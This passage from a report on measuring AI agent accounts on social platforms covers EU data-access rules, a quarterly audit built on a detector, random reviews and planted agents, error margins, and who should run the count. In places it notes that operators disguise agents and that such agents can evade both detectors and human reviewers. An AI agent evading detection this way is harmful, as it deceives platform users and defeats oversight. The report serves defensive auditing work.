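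Researchers have also won access in court. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to X's public data, without quotas, until the end of June. The nonprofit wanted to study foreign interference and bot networks around the Hungarian election, according to Hausfeld's *Data access under the DSA*. The court accepted this as research on a systemic risk, which suggests that a count of covert agents could qualify too.

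In July, the European Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out.

Even if platforms complied fully, an auditor might still have a poor sampling frame. For *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) ran controlled accounts on Instagram and TikTok during two elections and recorded every post the platforms showed them. They then looked for the same posts through the official research interfaces. Instagram's interface left out 49.35% of the posts because their accounts had too few followers. TikTok's supplied 32 of the 186 data fields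 that a browser receives, and the missing fields included labels for AI-generated content. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks. A count based on such data would miss small accounts and removed ones, and therefore many new bots, which are often both.

### What the rules can supply

| Needed to count agents | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
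|---|---|---|
| Posts and profiles | Yes, with gaps | Yes |
| Accounts that only read | Mostly not | Researchers can request them |
| Who saw which posts | No | Yes, listed as an example |
| Accounts the platform removed | No | Yes, listed as an example |
| IP addresses and device data | No | Researchers can request them, but they are not among the examples |
| An owner's instructions to an agent | No | Only if the platform runs the agent |

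IP addresses and device data matter most for finding operators. The regulation's list of examples is open-ended, so a regulator could grant access to both. But both are personal data, and a platform could object that sharing them would reveal how it catches fakes. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data", and that platforms interpret the term narrowly to mean predefined, aggregated datasets. Such datasets would be useless to an auditor, who has to examine individual accounts.

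The law also doesn't cover most of the places where agents act. Moltbook and the ordinary shops and booking sites that browsing agents visit are too small. ChatGPT's designation might let a researcher ask OpenAI how many agent sessions it hosts, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI could argue that the designation doesn't cover its agent.

### A count that an auditor could repeat each quarter

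Suppose an auditor does get access to a large platform's private data. It could then run the following count every three months.

1. The auditor fixes the definition and the frame in advance. It might count any account whose posts and other actions come mostly from an AI agent, even if a person approves each one, which would include the Zurich team's accounts on Reddit. The frame could be all accounts active on one randomly chosen day each week, including those that only read. The platform saves the data that night, so accounts it removes later stay in the count.
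2. A detector scores every account in the frame and flags those above a threshold.
3. The auditor draws one random sample from the flagged accounts and another from the unflagged ones.
4. It adds accounts whose status it knows, some run by its own agents and some by people whose identity it has checked. It leaves these out of the total.
5. Expert reviewers examine all of these accounts with the help of private data. They don't know which ones the detector flagged or which ones the auditor added.
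6. The auditor calculates the share of agents, corrects it for the reviewers' errors and publishes both.

Suppose the detector flags 3% of accounts. The reviewers examine 2,000 flagged accounts and confirm that 40% are agents. They also examine 8,000 unflagged accounts and find that 0.5% are agents.

| | Share of all accounts | Reviewed | Found to be agents | Agents as a share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
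| Flagged | 3% | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 0.03 × 0.40 = 1.2% |
| Unflagged | 97% | 8,000 | 40 (0.5%) | 0.97 × 0.005 = 0.485% |
| Total | 100% | 10,000 | 840 | 1.7% |

The prevalence is 1.7%. An auditor who trusted the detector would have reported 3%, and one who checked only the flagged accounts would have reported 1.2%. The unflagged accounts contain 0.485 / 1.685, or 29%, of all agents, although reviewers found only 40 of them. (Dividing the 840 agents by the 10,000 reviews would give 8.4%, which is far too high because the auditor deliberately reviewed a larger share of the flagged accounts.)

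To get the margin of error, let W be a group's share of all accounts, a the share of its reviewed accounts that are agents, and n the number reviewed. The 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(sum over both groups of W² × a(1 − a) / n)

The margin of error is 0.16 percentage points, so the interval runs from 1.5% to 1.8%. Accounts the detector did not flag contribute 84% of the variance, so they get most of the reviews. Reviewing 10,000 accounts drawn at random, without a detector, would give a margin of 0.25 points. Reducing that margin to 0.16 would take about 24,000 reviews, about 14,000 more than with the detector.

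This design has a big advantage over correcting a flagged share with last year's error rates, because it doesn't assume the detector still works as well as it did. Suppose operators disguise their agents and the detector's sensitivity drops from 71% to 40%, while the number of agents stays the same. More agents go unflagged, but the reviewers find correspondingly more among the unflagged accounts they check. The estimate stays at about 1.7%, and the margin grows only to 0.22 points.

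Comparing two such counts can reveal a change as small as about 0.25 percentage points, so a rise from 1.7% to 2% would show up from one quarter to the next, but a rise to 1.8% would not.

### When the reviewers are wrong

The interval of 1.5% to 1.8% accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the reviewers label every account correctly, and if they make fairly small errors, the true figure could be well outside the interval.

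| Reviewers' errors | True prevalence | Share of agents among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 29% |
| They miss a quarter of agents | 2.2% | 29% |
| They miss 10% of flagged agents and 40% of unflagged ones | 2.1% | 38% |
| They mistake 0.25% of humans for agents | 1.4% | 17% |
| They mistake 0.5% of humans for agents | 1.2% | 0% |

In the last row, the reviewers correctly identify 99.5% of humans, which would be remarkable for this kind of work, yet all 40 of the unflagged accounts they labeled as agents could be people. The third row is also realistic, since an agent that fooled the detector may also be good at fooling reviewers.

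The verified humans show how often reviewers mistake a person for an agent. If reviewers label 3,000 of them without a mistake, the error rate is probably below 0.1%, so these mistakes would shift the estimate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The auditor should invite people at random from the platform's users, include some who write in a second language or use accessibility software, and check that they run their accounts themselves, which a personhood credential alone wouldn't prove. Volunteers may still be easier to recognise as human than people who decline.

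The auditor can use the planted agents to measure how many agents the detector and the reviewers miss. With 500 planted agents, it could estimate a reviewer sensitivity of 80% to within 3.5 percentage points. It should calculate reviewer sensitivity separately for the planted agents that the detector missed. If there are 150 of those and the reviewers recognise 60%, the margin is about eight points. The auditor can then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each group, with the reviewers in place of the detector.

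The planted agents also provide a check on the whole count. In the example, the reviews imply that the detector catches 71% of agents (1.2 out of 1.685). If it catches 95% of the planted agents, either the planted agents are easier to detect than real ones or the reviewers have mistaken some unflagged people for agents.

The auditor should publish these error rates each quarter in a table, with their uncertainty intervals, the number of accounts behind each rate and the number of volunteers who declined. Twitter published none of this with its "fewer than 5%" estimate. Keeping the detector's features secret would do little harm, since the estimate doesn't depend on trusting the detector.

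### Shares of views and numbers of operators

The same reviews are less suited to estimating how much of what people read comes from agents, because a random sample of accounts would include too few of the most active ones. On the day Pfeffer and colleagues recorded, 0.44% of accounts wrote half of all tweets, and a random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain only about 44 of these.

The auditor should draw a separate sample of, say, 2,000 views, meaning occasions when a post appeared on someone's screen, and reviewers should examine the accounts that wrote those posts. If 5% of the views are of agents' posts, the margin of error is about one percentage point. Some viewers will themselves be agents, so this measures people's exposure to agents' posts only roughly.

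Counting operators requires a different weighting, because an operator with 1,000 accounts is 1,000 times as likely to appear in a sample as an operator with one. Suppose a platform has 1.7 million agent accounts. Half belong to operators with one account each, and half to operators with 1,000 each. A sample of 100 agent accounts will contain about 50 of each kind, which makes large operators look as common as small ones. If the auditor instead counts each account from a large operator as one thousandth of an operator, the estimate is 50.05 operators per 100 accounts, or 850,850 in total. Only 850 of these operators are large, and an investigator who found them could shut down half the agent accounts.

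The operator count will be the least certain of the three results, because reviewers can link accounts to an operator only through private data such as shared devices, payment cards and IP addresses. An operator who keeps their accounts separate will look like many, while a university network could make hundreds of students look like one operator.

For browsing agents, the auditor would count sessions in the logs of randomly selected websites that agree to take part. Planting agents is easier there, because a visit to a shop needn't involve another person. Signed visits also supply additional known agents. Reviewing is harder, because a two-minute session leaves little for an expert to examine.

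### Cost, privacy and planted accounts

Including the known accounts and the sample of views, reviewers would judge about 15,500 accounts a quarter. If two people each spent 15 minutes on every account, the reviews would take 7,750 hours, or about 16 full-time reviewers. At $60 an hour, that would cost $465,000 a quarter, plus the cost of the secure computing environment and recruiting volunteers. The labellers for Botometer's 2017 estimate took far less time per account, but they often disagreed.

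An auditor could save money by having a language model do the first review, but if the model overlooks the same agents as the detector, the review of unflagged accounts will miss them too and the count will look more accurate than it is. If the budget has to be cut, it would be safer to run the count half as often than to spend half as much time on each account.

Privacy is a more serious problem. About 9,160 of the 10,000 sampled accounts in the example belong to people, and strangers would look at their connection data without their consent. The auditor could reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers derived facts, such as "400 other accounts use this device", and hiding the address itself. Reviewers don't need to read private messages. The regulation already requires secure environments to log who viewed which data. The auditor should not pass its findings on individual accounts to the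 platform, except perhaps for serious crime, because some of the people it mislabels would lose their accounts.

Planting agents raises the same problem of consent as the Zurich experiment. Bekavac and Palmieri avoided this problem because their controlled accounts only collected what the platforms showed them. An auditor's agents would have to post something to test the whole detector. They could stick to harmless topics and avoid claiming personal experiences, sending private messages or trying to persuade anyone. The auditor could announce the programme in advance without naming the accounts, and an ethics board should approve the plan. Even so, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act might rule out undisclosed agents that reply to users in Europe.

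These limits make the measurement worse, because polite agents that chat about recipes are poor stand-ins for fraudsters. The sensitivity measured on them will probably be too high for the agents an overseer worries about most. The limits still seem worth keeping, as long as the auditor reports the result as a sensitivity for harmless agents.

### Who should run it

A platform could run the count most cheaply, and nobody else would need to see its users' data. But outsiders couldn't check the labels, just as they couldn't check those behind Twitter's figure, and a company that sells advertising has an interest in reporting a low number.

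Regulators can force companies to hand over data. In October 2026, London's High Court rejected a challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to demands for data from the British regulator Ofcom (*Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, The Straits Times, 2026). The demands covered figures such as how many users had seen harmful content, and X had said that complying would cost it millions of pounds. Ofcom is much better placed than a university to obtain data, but many people would object to a government agency examining who is behind anonymous accounts, some of which criticise the government.

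More people would trust independent researchers to do the labelling, but these researchers have little power or protection. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that a committee of the US House of Representatives has published the names of European disinformation researchers, and that the US has imposed sanctions on some people involved in enforcing the Act. They also report that X's lawyers portrayed the Berlin nonprofit's research as an attempt to interfere in elections.

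Europe already has a yearly reporting process that could include a count of AI agent activity. Large platforms must publish risk assessments along with reports by outside auditors, and the latest set came out at the end of 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). But according to Bekavac and Palmieri, these auditors have so far mostly checked whether procedures exist, and X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report of the first round.

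The best arrangement is probably to split the work. A regulator would order the count, set the definition and charge the platforms for it. Each platform would supply the data in a secure environment and run the detector. An independent body, which the platform can neither choose nor dismiss, would draw the samples, plant the agents, employ the reviewers and publish the results. The platform could still cheat by leaving accounts out of the frame, but the independent body could notice because some of its planted accounts would be missing.
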